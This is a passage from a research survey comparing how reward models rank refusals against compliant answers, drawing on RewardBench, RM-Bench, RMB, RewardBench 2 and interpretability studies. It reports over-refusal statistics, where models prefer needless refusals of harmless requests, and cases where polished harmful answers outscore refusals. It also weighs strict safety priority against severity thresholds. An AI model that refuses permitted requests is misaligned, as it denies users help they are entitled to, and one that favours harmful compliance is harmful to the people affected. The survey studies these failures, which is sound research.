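*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its safety section has 740 pairs of responses, each with a refusal and an answer that complies with the request. A reward model should score the refusal higher in the 490 pairs where the request is harmful, and the answer higher in the 250 where the request only sounds dangerous.

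ArmoRM scored 92.2% on this section, against 87.8% for FsfairX-LLaMA3, a single-score reward model also based on Llama-3 8B. The scores combine both kinds of request, so the 4.4-point lead could mean that ArmoRM ranked harmful answers first less often, needless refusals first less often, or both.

The published results for each subset allow a separate error rate for each kind of request.

| Reward model | Harmful request, answer wins | Harmless request, refusal wins | Published safety average |
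|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8% | 13% | 92.2 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 15% | 6% | 88.2 |
| StableLM-2-12B-Chat | 11% | 43% | 82.6 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 14% | 58% | 76.3 |
| Ziya-LLaMA-7B-Reward | 49% | 10% | 60.2 |
| UltraRM-13B | 61% | 5% | 54.3 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 59% | 8% | 52.9 |

The published averages differ by up to about five points from the ones these counts imply, perhaps because Lambert and colleagues weighted the subsets differently.

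Lambert and colleagues sort the models into three groups. ArmoRM and Starling mostly score responses to both kinds of request correctly. StableLM and Qwen tend to score refusals higher whatever the request, and the last three models in the table tend to score compliance higher. Lambert and colleagues attribute the results for UltraRM and Zephyr to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety.

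A single average score doesn't show these differences. Suppose three reward models each get 148 of the 740 pairs wrong, for a score of 80%. The first is wrong on 20% of each kind of request. The second never ranks a harmful answer first, but ranks a refusal first for 59% of the harmless requests. The third gets every harmless request right, but ranks the harmful answer first for 30% of the harmful requests. Always picking the refusal would score 66%, higher than any of the last three models in the table.

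The closest published figure to a reversal rate for ArmoRM is its 8% error rate, or 38 errors in 490 pairs. Of those errors, 28 come from a subset of 136 questions from the Do-Not-Answer dataset. The errors rule out strict safety priority in practice, but their cause is unclear. RewardBench has no pairs in which the safe response is also the more helpful one, so there is no ordinary error rate to compare with, and the safety score may not have reflected the harm in those 38 answers.

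Training data can affect safety scores as much as design does. Two versions of the Zephyr model differed only in how their developers had filtered one preference dataset, yet they scored 74.3% and 61.0% on safety.

### When the harmful answer is more polished

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the style of a response can outweigh its content. Its safety section has 284 harmful requests and 157 that only sound harmful. For the harmful requests, GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and a version of Llama modified to comply with such requests wrote the harmful answers.

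Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every style of refusal with every style of harmful answer gives nine comparisons per request.

| | Short harmful answer | Detailed harmful answer | Formatted harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed refusal | Easy | Normal | Hard |
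| Formatted refusal | Easy | Easy | Normal |

A comparison is "easy" when the response that should win has the richer style, "normal" when the styles match, and "hard" when the response that should win is plainer. For requests that only sound harmful, the good answer should win instead of the refusal, so a hard comparison pairs it with a more polished refusal.

The published results include several multi-objective models, but not ArmoRM. NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B scores qualities such as correctness and verbosity separately, and the two SteerLM models and the Mistral-7B model below also predict several qualities. Skywork and FsfairX each give a single score. The table shows how often each model ranked the right response first.

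| Reward model | Harmful request, easy | Harmful request, hard | Harmless request, easy | Harmless request, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9% | 97.2% | 96.4% | 89.6% |
| Nemotron-340B | 98.8% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 65.8% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 97.8% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 57.5% |
| SteerLM-13B | 73.4% | 16.7% | 96.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral-7B for DPA | 64.4% | 28.9% | 89.2% | 68.4% |
| SteerLM-70B | 23.8% | 74.9% | 29.9% | 64.5% |

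For the first three models, a polished style does little to help a harmful answer. FsfairX's reversal rate rises from 2.2% in easy comparisons to 5.4% when the styles match and 7.0% in hard comparisons. Its large drop, from 96.8% to 57.5%, occurs on harmless requests, where a well-presented refusal often beats a plainer but useful answer. Style bias in these models therefore leads mainly to over-refusal.

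The next two models are much less safe. SteerLM-13B ranks the harmful answer first in 83% of the hard comparisons. SteerLM-70B has the opposite bias and does better when the right response is plainer. Scoring several qualities separately doesn't stop style from biasing a model's rankings.

Liu and colleagues say they determined the accuracy of multi-objective models by comparing the scores element by element. They don't explain how they counted a pair when the refusal scored higher on one element and the harmful answer scored higher on another, so these results may differ from what a combined score would give.

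Other results separate the effect of training data from that of the model. Liu and colleagues tested four reward models of the same series and size, each trained on 60,000 preference pairs from a different source. These are their results on harmful requests.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 89.2% | 90.1% | 88.3% |
| Nectar | 95.5% | 88.2% | 70.0% |
| StackExchange | 86.2% | 49.2% | 16.6% |
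| Chatbot Arena | 87.1% | 45.5% | 8.3% |

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, includes comparisons made specifically for harmlessness, and the model trained on it barely reacts to style. StackExchange is a set of question-and-answer sites, and Chatbot Arena collects users' votes between chatbots. The models trained on those two do no better than chance when the styles match, and otherwise mostly choose the more polished response. A reward model that has learned little about harm has little basis for rejecting a polished but harmful response, so its high score on easy comparisons is almost no evidence of safety.

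### Why polish is not helpfulness

A response can become more polished without becoming more useful. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model scored answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about quantum superposition. It gave a short correct answer 4.48 points and a version that wrongly named quantum entanglement 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics made the wrong version longer but no more helpful, yet raised its score to 4.66, above the correct answer's.

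The styles in RM-Bench also change more than presentation. Across the safety section, the responses that should win average 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the short style, 172 in the detailed style and 385 in the formatted style. The responses that should lose average 29, 183 and 438. GPT-4o had instructions to remove the formatting without altering the content, yet the resulting plain-text versions, which make up the detailed style, are less than half as long as the formatted ones.

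In one example, a user asks how to get around a bank's security system. The short refusal is a single sentence, while the formatted refusal suggests contacting the bank and securing one's accounts. The formatted harmful answer also explains more steps than the short one. A hard comparison can therefore pair a one-sentence refusal with a more detailed harmful answer, which widens the gap in both helpfulness and style.

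If a reward model's accuracy falls from easy to hard comparisons, the cause could therefore be formatting, length or real helpfulness. A compensatory ranking would produce a rise like FsfairX's, from 2.2% to 7.0%, but so would a pure preference for longer text. The normal comparisons control for style but don't grade helpfulness, so they can't identify the cause either.

### Smaller differences in safety

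In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on finer distinctions. They used 1,021 harmful requests, mostly from real conversations, and kept only those that an early Mistral model had failed to answer harmlessly. For each request, GPT-4 listed up to five features of a harmless response, then rated responses from 1 to 5 by how many of those features they had. Zhou and colleagues paired responses whose ratings differed by less than 2.5 points, so a pair could contain two harmless responses of different quality. They built a separate set of helpfulness pairs in a similar way.

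ArmoRM ranked 78.7% of the helpfulness pairs correctly, but 66.3% of the harmlessness pairs. In a harder version of the test, a model had to rank one good response above every worse one in a list. ArmoRM did this for 63.6% of the helpfulness lists and 49.7% of the harmlessness lists.

These figures are far worse than ArmoRM's 92.2% on RewardBench, but the tests measure different abilities. RewardBench mostly requires a model to distinguish refusal from compliance. RMB also requires it to distinguish a good refusal from a mediocre one, or a harmful answer from a slightly worse one. ArmoRM's safety score comes from labels with only two values, "safe" and "unsafe", which may be why it struggles with differences of degree.

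The labels in RMB are also noisy. GPT-4's ratings matched human judgements on 78.0% of a sample of harmlessness pairs, so a reward model that always agreed with the human judges would score only about 78%. GPT-4o scored highest, at 81.4%, perhaps partly because it judges as GPT-4 does. Among the models that output a score, Starling-RM-34B was best at 79.5%, and Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B got 75.9%, so noise alone doesn't explain ArmoRM's result.

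Results also varied widely by kind of harm. On sexual content, some models were right more than 70% of the time while others did worse than chance. All the models were weak on privacy and intellectual property. A single reversal rate for "unsafe" responses would hide these differences.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that it is hard for one reward model to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness well. As evidence, they ranked their ten best models on each goal and found a correlation of −0.57 between the two rankings. They suggest this is because the goals conflict when a request is dangerous and because they reward different styles, with helpfulness favouring detail and harmlessness favouring refusal. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that reward models trained on both goals don't consistently match models trained on one.

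The correlation of −0.57 is weak evidence, partly because a value like that could easily arise by chance with only ten models. Zhou and colleagues also chose the ten models with the best overall scores, which pushes the correlation down because a model that is mediocre at one goal can get into that group only by being good at the other. Across all 19 models on their leaderboard, the pairwise results give a rank correlation of about +0.7, meaning that models that judge helpfulness well usually judge harmlessness well too.

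Neither correlation shows how a model ranks a pair in which one response is safer and the other is more helpful. RMB labels each pair for only one goal, so a reward model could do well on both sets and still let a large gain in helpfulness outweigh a loss of safety.

### Two scores for the same response

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) comes closer to showing the conflict itself, because an appendix plots each response's scores from both Meta's safety and helpfulness reward models. The responses come from Meta's safety test set, with safe and unsafe ones plotted separately. Some safe responses have high safety scores and low helpfulness scores, while some unsafe ones have the reverse. Pairing one of these safe responses with one of these unsafe ones would give a conflict pair with wide gaps on both scales.

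If any of these unsafe responses scores below 0.15 for safety, Meta's cutoff prevents a high helpfulness score from making up for it. The plots cover single responses, not pairs, so they show that the two models disagree but not how often the combined score ranks a pair wrongly.

### Reward models since 2024

Scores on these tests have risen. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark, on which reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. Its safety section has 450 requests, each with one response that declines and three that comply, and the model must score the refusal highest. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

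Safety was one of the easier sections, and all 21 models in the main results table scored between 88.1% and 96.9% on it. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall in 2025, scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. General-purpose language models acting as judges were towards the lower end of the safety range, with 89.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 88.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

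A score of 96.7% means that at least one of the three complying responses outscored the refusal on about 15 of the 450 requests. The reversal rate for individual pairs is therefore between 1.1%, if only one did each time, and 3.3%, if all three did. That is probably well below ArmoRM's 8% on RewardBench, although the requests differ.

In RewardBench 2's safety section, unlike the original's, the correct response is always the one that declines, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would score 100%. Its needless refusals would show up only in other sections, if at all.

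Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models and found that Skywork's preference data was particularly helpful for safety, while another dataset, Tulu, was better for factual accuracy. Combining the two gave the best average score.

A reward model's high accuracy on the original test items may drop when those items are changed slightly. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measured how such changes affect reward models' judgements. Nearly all the models showed a high risk of failure on the safety sections of RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The risk was higher on RewardBench 2, and several times higher for models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and InternLM2-20B-Reward. These results measure how much performance degrades, so they can't be converted into reversal rates.

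The same benchmarks were still in use in 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* reported RewardBench and RewardBench 2 safety scores for language models that judge responses using written criteria. Newer tests of this kind still compare right and wrong responses without measuring how much more helpful the wrong one is.

### Removing the style bias

A September 2026 experiment shows how trying to improve a reward model's rankings by removing style bias can go wrong. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on about 75,000 of Skywork's preference pairs, starting from Google's Gemma 2 9B. They then estimated how giving each training pair more weight would change the model's errors on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. From these estimates, they calculated weights that should make the model worse at easy comparisons and better at hard ones, and trained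 a new model with those weights. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the 5.3% of pairs whose weights were negative.

Average accuracy on hard comparisons across all subjects rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while overall accuracy barely changed. The safety results were mixed. The table also shows a second version, in which Wang and colleagues set a separate goal for each subject and treated harmful and harmless requests as two subjects.

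| Comparison | Original | One goal for all subjects | Separate goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, easy | 99.1% | 92.8% | 98.3% |
| Harmful request, normal | 98.6% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Harmful request, hard | 96.9% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| Harmless request, easy | 96.3% | 52.2% | 94.6% |
| Harmless request, normal | 92.2% | 75.4% | 93.2% |
| Harmless request, hard | 74.9% | 89.1% | 84.7% |

With one goal for all subjects, the reversal rate in hard comparisons on harmful requests fell from 3.1% to 0.2%. But on harmless requests, the new model now ranked a short refusal above a detailed, useful answer almost half the time. It had learned to favour shorter responses, and in these pairs the shorter response is often the refusal. Testing only the harmful requests would therefore have suggested that the model had become safer.

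Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a refusal no more than half as long. Training on these pairs discourages needless refusals, but it also rewards length, so the method had cut their average weight to 0.27 and reversed more than a quarter of them. When the researchers restored the pairs' normal weight and trained again, accuracy on easy comparisons with harmless requests fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1. The gain on hard comparisons across all subjects was just as large as before.

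Setting separate goals avoided most of the damage from the start. It still raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 10.2 points overall and by 9.8 points on harmless requests. The reversal rate on harmful requests hardly changed, which suggests most of the apparent safety gain in the first version came from favouring short responses.

Part of the improvement on RM-Bench is to be expected, since the goals came from the same benchmark used for scoring. On RewardBench 2, which Wang and colleagues used only to choose their settings, average accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.0% with one goal and to 73.1% with separate goals. The weights also worked for larger and smaller Gemma models, but with one goal they raised a Llama model's accuracy on hard comparisons by only 2.8 points.

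Other recent reward models have the same weakness. According to Wang and colleagues, Fein and colleagues (2026) found persistent biases towards features such as length in five reward models, including some from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which did well on RewardBench 2's safety section.

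## Do the safety and helpfulness scores measure different things?

A lexicographic rule that puts safety first ranks responses by their safety scores. If those scores rise with helpfulness as well as with safety, a helpful but unsafe response can score higher on safety than a safer, less helpful one and be ranked above it.

### How helpfulness can distort a safety score

Suppose a learned safety score equals s + k·h, where s is the response's actual safety, h is its helpfulness, and k is how much one extra unit of helpfulness raises the score. In a conflict pair, the safer response then leads on the learned score by

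Δs − k·Δh.

The rule is stated as lexicographic, but it lets helpfulness offset safety at a rate of 1/k units of helpfulness per unit of safety. When Δh is larger than Δs/k, the lead becomes negative and the less safe response ranks first. With k = 0.25, for example, a lead of more than four units in helpfulness outweighs a one-unit loss in safety.

A larger safety weight doesn't solve the problem. A weighted sum that uses the distorted score works out as

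h + w·(s + k·h) = (1 + w·k)·h + w·s,

so the exchange rate is w / (1 + w·k) instead of w. With k = 0.25, a weight of 4 gives an exchange rate of 2, a weight of 20 gives 3.3, and a weight of 100 gives 3.8. No weight can bring it to 4.

The distortion can also go the other way. If k is −0.25, more helpful responses get lower safety scores, and at a safety weight of 4 this penalty cancels the reward for helpfulness. At any higher weight, the less helpful of two equally safe responses scores higher overall, which encourages over-refusal.

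A tester can't find k from the correlation between the two scores, because safety and helpfulness themselves can go together, as in the earlier bribery example. To find k, the tester has to change one quality while holding the other fixed.

### What the labels teach

Whether the two scores measure different things depends first on whether annotators judged different things. The annotators for *BeaverTails*, like those for Safe RLHF, judged helpfulness without regard to harm. In the harmlessness ranking, they had to place every safe response above every unsafe one.

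The paper's reward and cost models are separate networks that both start from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. On test data, the helpfulness reward was "not significantly correlated" with the safety label, while the cost scores clearly separated safe from unsafe responses. The helpfulness score therefore measured something other than safety and gave no protection against harm. Safe RLHF uses the same design, so its protection against harm has to come from the cost model.

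This is encouraging, but the evidence consists of plotted distributions without a correlation coefficient. An overall correlation near zero could also hide a positive correlation on some prompts and a negative one on others. More importantly, the plots compare the helpfulness score with the safety label, whereas a value of k above zero would be an error in the safety score. If two unsafe responses were equally harmful, the more helpful one could still get the lower cost.

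Two scores with different names can measure nearly the same thing. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset of human ratings, the correctness and helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.943, so either one accounts for about 89% of the variation in the other. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness is only 0.06. NVIDIA used this dataset to train Nemotron-340B's reward model, which has no safety score. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) lists the model's five outputs as helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

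Liu and colleagues plotted Nemotron's correctness scores against its verbosity scores for the responses in RM-Bench. Ideally, good responses would score higher on correctness whatever their length, and detailed responses would score higher on verbosity whether or not they were right. The correctness scores separated good responses from bad ones only in the safety section. In maths and code, the two groups overlapped heavily.

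So the output named "correctness" partly works as a safety score, but it often fails to detect wrong answers in maths. Liu and colleagues point out that the safety responses are much easier to tell apart, because one refuses and the other gives harmful information. The plot can't show whether the score responds to the harm or to the refusal, and it doesn't compare safety with helpfulness.

### Reward models trained on one goal or both

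In June 2026, Tanwar and Atanasova published the most direct study of how helpfulness and safety interact inside a reward model. They trained each of six small language models (three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2) separately on the helpfulness subset of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the harmlessness subset, and both together. With three random seeds for each combination, this gave 54 reward models, each outputting a single score.

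The table shows average accuracy on four tests. The first two come from XSTest, a set of prompts that are either harmful or only sound harmful. AlpacaEval's easy subset compares GPT-4 Turbo's answers with those of the much weaker Alpaca 7B. The LLMBar subset consists of trick comparisons in which the wrong response looks helpful.

| Training data | XSTest, refusal should win | XSTest, answer should win | AlpacaEval, easy | LLMBar, trick comparisons |
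|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.67% | 5.76% | 17.83% | 74.25% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.51% | 91.36% | 87.39% | 23.47% |
| Both | 86.08% | 63.91% | 88.44% | 21.35% |

On XSTest, the harmlessness-only models ranked the refusal first for nearly all the harmful requests, but also for 94% of the requests that deserved an answer. Their score is closer to a measure of refusal than of safety. The helpfulness-only models ranked the answer first for about nine in ten requests of either kind, so the two scores behave almost like opposites on this test.

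Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports the same opposition. Training on only helpfulness data or only harmlessness data gave accuracy on the other kind that was "significantly worse than chance". If the two measures were unrelated, accuracy would have been close to chance.

Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to deceptive responses, because the harmlessness-only models did well on LLMBar. But the same models ranked Alpaca 7B's answers above GPT-4 Turbo's 82% of the time. A general bias against responses that look helpful would explain both results, since it would lead a model to reject an impressive response whether it was a trick or the better answer.

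### How much the mixed models kept

To measure what is lost in joint training, Tanwar and Atanasova define behavioural retention:

retention = (comparisons that both the mixed model and at least one single-goal model get right) / (comparisons that at least one single-goal model gets right).

Retention is the share of comparisons the mixed model gets right, out of those that at least one single-goal model gets right. It averaged 0.62 on harmlessness tasks and 0.57 on helpfulness tasks. Retention was high for simple distinctions, at 0.87 for refusing offensive requests and 0.96 for AlpacaEval's hard subset. It was only 0.33 for the Do-Not-Answer questions and 0.24 for the LLMBar subset in the table.

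These averages sound worse than they are. When one single-goal model nearly always favours refusals and the other nearly always favours answers, at least one of them is right on almost every refusal comparison. Retention is then close to the mixed model's ordinary accuracy, which averaged 61% on the harmlessness tasks. The mixed model also shouldn't keep everything the single-goal models got right, since some of their correct choices came from a bias that happened to match the test.

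Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF data is better evidence that joint training hurts performance. The mixed version of the smallest SmolLM2 model (135 million parameters) scored 64.4%, while the single-goal versions each scored above 70% on their own data. The mixed version of the largest model (1.7 billion parameters) scored 73.2%, only about one point less than the single-goal versions. The GPT-2 models showed no such improvement with size, and their mixed versions trailed by roughly three to seven points.

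Even when a mixed model ranked a pair correctly, its scores tended to be closer to zero than those of the single-goal models. Smaller margins make a ranking easier to overturn if a designer later adds another term to the score.

### Neurons that serve both goals

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause in the networks' neurons, the individual internal units that each produce a number called an activation. For each model, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on that model's training data, set those activations to zero and tested the model again.

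Removing the harmlessness-only models' top neurons lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by an average of 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness-only models, the same procedure lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons support the goal their model was trained on and suppress the other.

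The gains on the other goal are weak evidence of suppression. The harmlessness-only models' accuracy on XSTest fell from 98.67% to about 71% where the refusal should win, and rose from 5.76% to about 33% where the answer should win. Both results moved towards 50%, the accuracy expected from random choice. Damaging any part of a network that produces a strong bias would have this effect, even if the damaged neurons were unrelated to the opposite goal.

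The results for the mixed models are more informative. About half of the neurons selected for either goal were selected for both, compared with 30% in random selections that kept the same number of neurons in each layer. The next table shows the effect of switching off each group of neurons in these models.

| Neurons switched off | Change on harmlessness tasks | Change on helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
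| Selected for both goals | −10.00 points | −4.40 points |
| Selected for harmlessness only | −1.18 points | −0.76 points |
| Selected for helpfulness only | 0.00 points | −0.83 points |

An overlap of one half implies that the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, but size alone doesn't explain the gap between 10 points and about 1. The shared group may also contain general-purpose neurons. The selection favours highly active neurons, and both single-goal models started from the same language model, so neurons that respond strongly to almost any text would appear in both lists. Switching them off would harm every task.

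Tanwar and Atanasova also tested whether the shared neurons carry the same information for both goals. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the helpfulness-only model into the mixed model, then did the same with activations from the harmlessness-only model. A task scored +1 if both sets of activations changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

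On the eight harmlessness tasks, the average score was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for randomly chosen ones. The negative score is the study's best evidence that the goals compete for the same neurons, because general-purpose neurons that had the same function in both models would not produce one. However, this evidence is limited by the small number of tasks, most of which compare refusals with answers. On the 17 helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 for shared neurons and +0.09 for random ones, too close to zero to show much of a conflict.

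### Whether separate outputs avoid the conflict

Tanwar and Atanasova's models each have only one output, so a neuron that helps one goal and hurts the other has to affect the same score. A model with separate heads is less constrained. Its scores typically take the form

safety = u·f and helpfulness = v·f,

where f is the list of activations in the network's last layer, and u and v are the lists of weights that the two heads give them. If a neuron is more active for refusals, the safety head can give it a positive weight and the helpfulness head a negative one. The conflict inside the network need not become a conflict between the scores.

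Sharing f can still cause errors, because if training on helpfulness changes f, it also changes the safety score, even when u stays the same. ArmoRM avoids this by keeping the underlying network fixed while it trains the heads, but its safety head can then use only the distinctions that the network had already learned. If two responses produce nearly the same f, no choice of u can give them very different safety scores. Safe RLHF uses separate networks for its reward and cost models, so training one doesn't change the other, although either can still learn a misleading cue from its labels.

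Wen and colleagues take a more favourable view of sharing. They train their reward model's helpfulness and harmlessness heads together, and argue that each benefits from what the network learns for the other. They also cite a theoretical result that joint training eventually gives a lower average error than training the heads separately. But a lower average error doesn't show how well the heads do on conflict pairs, where safety and helpfulness diverge. These pairs are rare in some datasets, so a model could improve on most responses and still get worse on them.

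The theory in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) has a similar gap. It assumes that the sum of the scores for individual qualities tends to rise with overall preference, because better responses usually improve on several qualities at once. But the sum can rise even if one quality falls, as safety does in a conflict pair where people prefer the more helpful response.

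Model size may also explain part of the disagreement. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, Bai and colleagues found that making harmlessness count ten times as much in training lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones and can score each kind differently. ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the largest model Tanwar and Atanasova trained, so their results may overstate the interference in a model that large.

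### Inside ArmoRM and Skywork

The study that introduced *reward-lens* in April 2026 examined two reward models of a more practical size, ArmoRM and an equally large single-score Skywork model. It used about 695 pairs from RewardBench, which it grouped into 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

The library divides each network into 64 components, two in each of its 32 layers. The final score is close to the sum of what the components add, so a researcher can calculate each one's contribution, a method called attribution. The study listed the ten largest contributors for each quality and measured the lists' overlap as the number of components on both divided by the number on at least one.

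In Skywork, this overlap ranged from 0.82 to 1.00, so any two lists shared nine or all ten components. In ArmoRM, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.67, or six to eight shared components. A component in the middle of ArmoRM's network was among the top ten for 139 of the 200 safety pairs, but it wasn't one of the three most frequent contributors for helpfulness or correctness. ArmoRM therefore appears to process the qualities somewhat more separately than Skywork, although any two lists still share more than half their components.

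These results describe ArmoRM's overall behaviour on groups of pairs, not its safety head. For this analysis, the library leaves out the gating layer and averages ArmoRM's 19 heads, so the safety head has one nineteenth of the weight. The differences between the lists could come from differences between the prompts.

Attribution was also a poor predictor of which components affect the score. The study replaced one component's activations for the preferred response with those for the rejected response, reran the network and recorded how much the score changed. The rank correlation between a component's attribution and the change it caused averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. For the safety pairs, it was −0.07 for Skywork and +0.08 for ArmoRM, neither distinguishable from zero.

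Each of these correlations used only one pair per quality, so the exact figures mean little. They are still a reason not to conclude that ArmoRM computes safety in different places from helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova changed activations and measured the effect, so this objection applies less to their experiments.

The study also represented each quality as a direction in the network's activations and compared the directions by cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. The cosines ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. The directions therefore all pointed broadly the same way, which seems to contradict the opposition between helpfulness and harmlessness in Tanwar and Atanasova's models.

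The two findings can both be true. The library can compute a quality's direction by averaging the difference between preferred and rejected responses across pairs that differ in that quality. If the helpfulness pairs compare good answers with poor ones, and the safety pairs compare refusals with harmful answers, both directions can share a component that represents "the better response" in general. In a conflict pair, the more helpful response is the less safe one, so the shared component can't favour both. The study reports only the range of cosines, so the cosine between safety and helpfulness could be anywhere in that range.

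The library's built-in bias tests are even smaller, with one to three pairs each. They suggest that ArmoRM rewards a confident tone and rich formatting while Skywork penalises both, but each of those comparisons uses only two pairs. If larger tests confirmed this, tone and formatting could distort ArmoRM's final score even if its safety head worked well.

*SAFER* (2025) instead looks for individual features related to safety. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then selects the features that differ most between preferred and rejected responses in safety data, and keeps those that GPT-4o rates most relevant to safety. This could help locate the source of a distorted score. But where the preferred response is usually a refusal, a feature that detects refusals will stand out as much as one that detects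 harm, and GPT-4o might rate both as relevant.

### Measuring the distortion directly

To estimate k, a study must hold harm constant, improve the rest of the response and record the safety score, and none of these studies does all three. The bathroom-cleaning responses described earlier would suit this test because they add useful tips while the dangerous advice stays the same.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety score rises from 0.20 to 0.26 to 0.32 as helpfulness rises one step at a time. In a second set of responses, helpfulness stays the same and each additional step of harm lowers the safety score by 0.24. Then k = 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25, so four steps of helpfulness offset one step of harm. If the safety score stayed at 0.20 throughout the first set, helpfulness would have no effect on it, at least for this kind of harm.

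The added material must not include warnings or safer alternatives, because these can make a response less harmful, which should raise a good safety score. For ArmoRM, the tester should record the safety score before and after the verbosity correction, because the correction could hide a positive k or make it look negative.

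## When is the safer-looking response the wrong one to prefer?

A reversal is an error only if the safer response should have won. To decide this, most public benchmarks treat the refusal as the safer response, so a reward model that always favoured refusals would score 100% on RewardBench 2's safety section. Favouring the refusal is right when someone asks for help with a burglary, but many requests are less clear.

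OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person may be preparing a Fourth of July show, doing a school project or building explosives. A refusal looks safer in all three cases but protects someone only in the third.

### Why some harms should not be for sale

The first argument for giving safety strict priority is that a weighted sum lets the user's gain offset the harm, even though the harm often falls on somebody else. If a user wants a senator's home address, a reply that adds directions and a map is more helpful than the bare address, but the senator gains nothing and never agreed to bear the harm. Most people wouldn't even want to count the extra helpfulness as a benefit in a case like this.

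Some harms are also too large to repair. If safety has a finite weight, enough slightly better essays can make up for one usable plan for a biological weapon. People who find that absurd want a rule that forbids the trade, as the Safety First axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues does for critically unsafe outcomes.

A strict rule also has practical advantages. An inflated helpfulness score can't raise an unsafe response above a safe one, and outsiders can check that safety is never traded for helpfulness more easily than they can check how much of one is traded for the other. However, the rule doesn't protect against errors in the safety score.

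### Why strict priority goes too far

Almost every useful answer carries some risk. Instructions for changing a tyre could lead to a crushed hand, while advice to call a mechanic is slightly safer. If safety has strict priority over helpfulness, the advice to call a mechanic scores higher, however small the difference in risk and however badly the user needs the instructions.

Refusals can also do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people ask which symptoms suggest a heart attack. A clear answer leads 500 people to call an ambulance who would otherwise have waited. It also wrongly reassures 5 people with unusual symptoms who would otherwise have called.

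If the safety score counts only the harm that a response causes, strict priority picks the refusal, because the answer harms 5 people and the refusal harms nobody. If the score also counts people left without help, strict priority picks the answer, because the refusal leaves 500 people without help and the answer harms only 5.

The dispute is therefore partly about what "safety" covers. The broader definition makes strict priority for safety easier to defend, but it counts much of a response's helpfulness in the safety score. It also requires annotators to estimate what happens to people who get no answer, which is harder than spotting dangerous instructions. The narrower definition keeps the labels simple but leaves out the 500.

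People can often look elsewhere when a model refuses. That makes the refusal less of a burden on them, but it also weakens the case for refusing, because someone with bad intentions can look elsewhere too.

### What a severity threshold solves

A threshold ranking keeps small risks from deciding which response is preferred. Suppose a user with a sore knee asks for exercises. One response recommends a physiotherapist, another describes gentle exercises and says to stop if the pain gets worse, and a third sets out an intensive programme and says to push through sharp pain.

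On PKU-SafeRLHF's severity scale, the gentle exercises risk minor harm, such as a day of soreness. The intensive programme risks moderate harm, an injury that needs medical treatment. Strict priority for safety ranks the referral first. A threshold between minor and moderate harm ranks the gentle exercises first, the referral second and the intensive programme last, no matter how detailed the programme is.

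The line between safe and unsafe responses has to account for how likely the harm is. Even gentle exercises could in rare cases tear a ligament, so nearly every response would fail if judged by its worst conceivable outcome. The acceptable likelihood should also shrink as the harm grows. A one-in-a-thousand chance is trivial when the harm is soreness, but not when it is helping someone cause mass casualties.

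The threshold only partly resolves the objection about refusals. Refusals win less often, because an unhelpful refusal loses to any more helpful response above the threshold. But sometimes every useful response is risky. A climber with a dislocated shoulder, two days from the nearest road, may need instructions that would be reckless in a city. A reward model with a threshold set for the city would still rank the refusal first.

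### The same answer for a different purpose

The user's purpose can change which response is better. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Let Them Down Easy!* with 45 neutral questions, each paired with an innocent and a malicious purpose. One question asks how to recover deleted messages from a phone. The innocent user is helping a relative get back family photos and messages, while the malicious one wants to expose someone else's private conversations.

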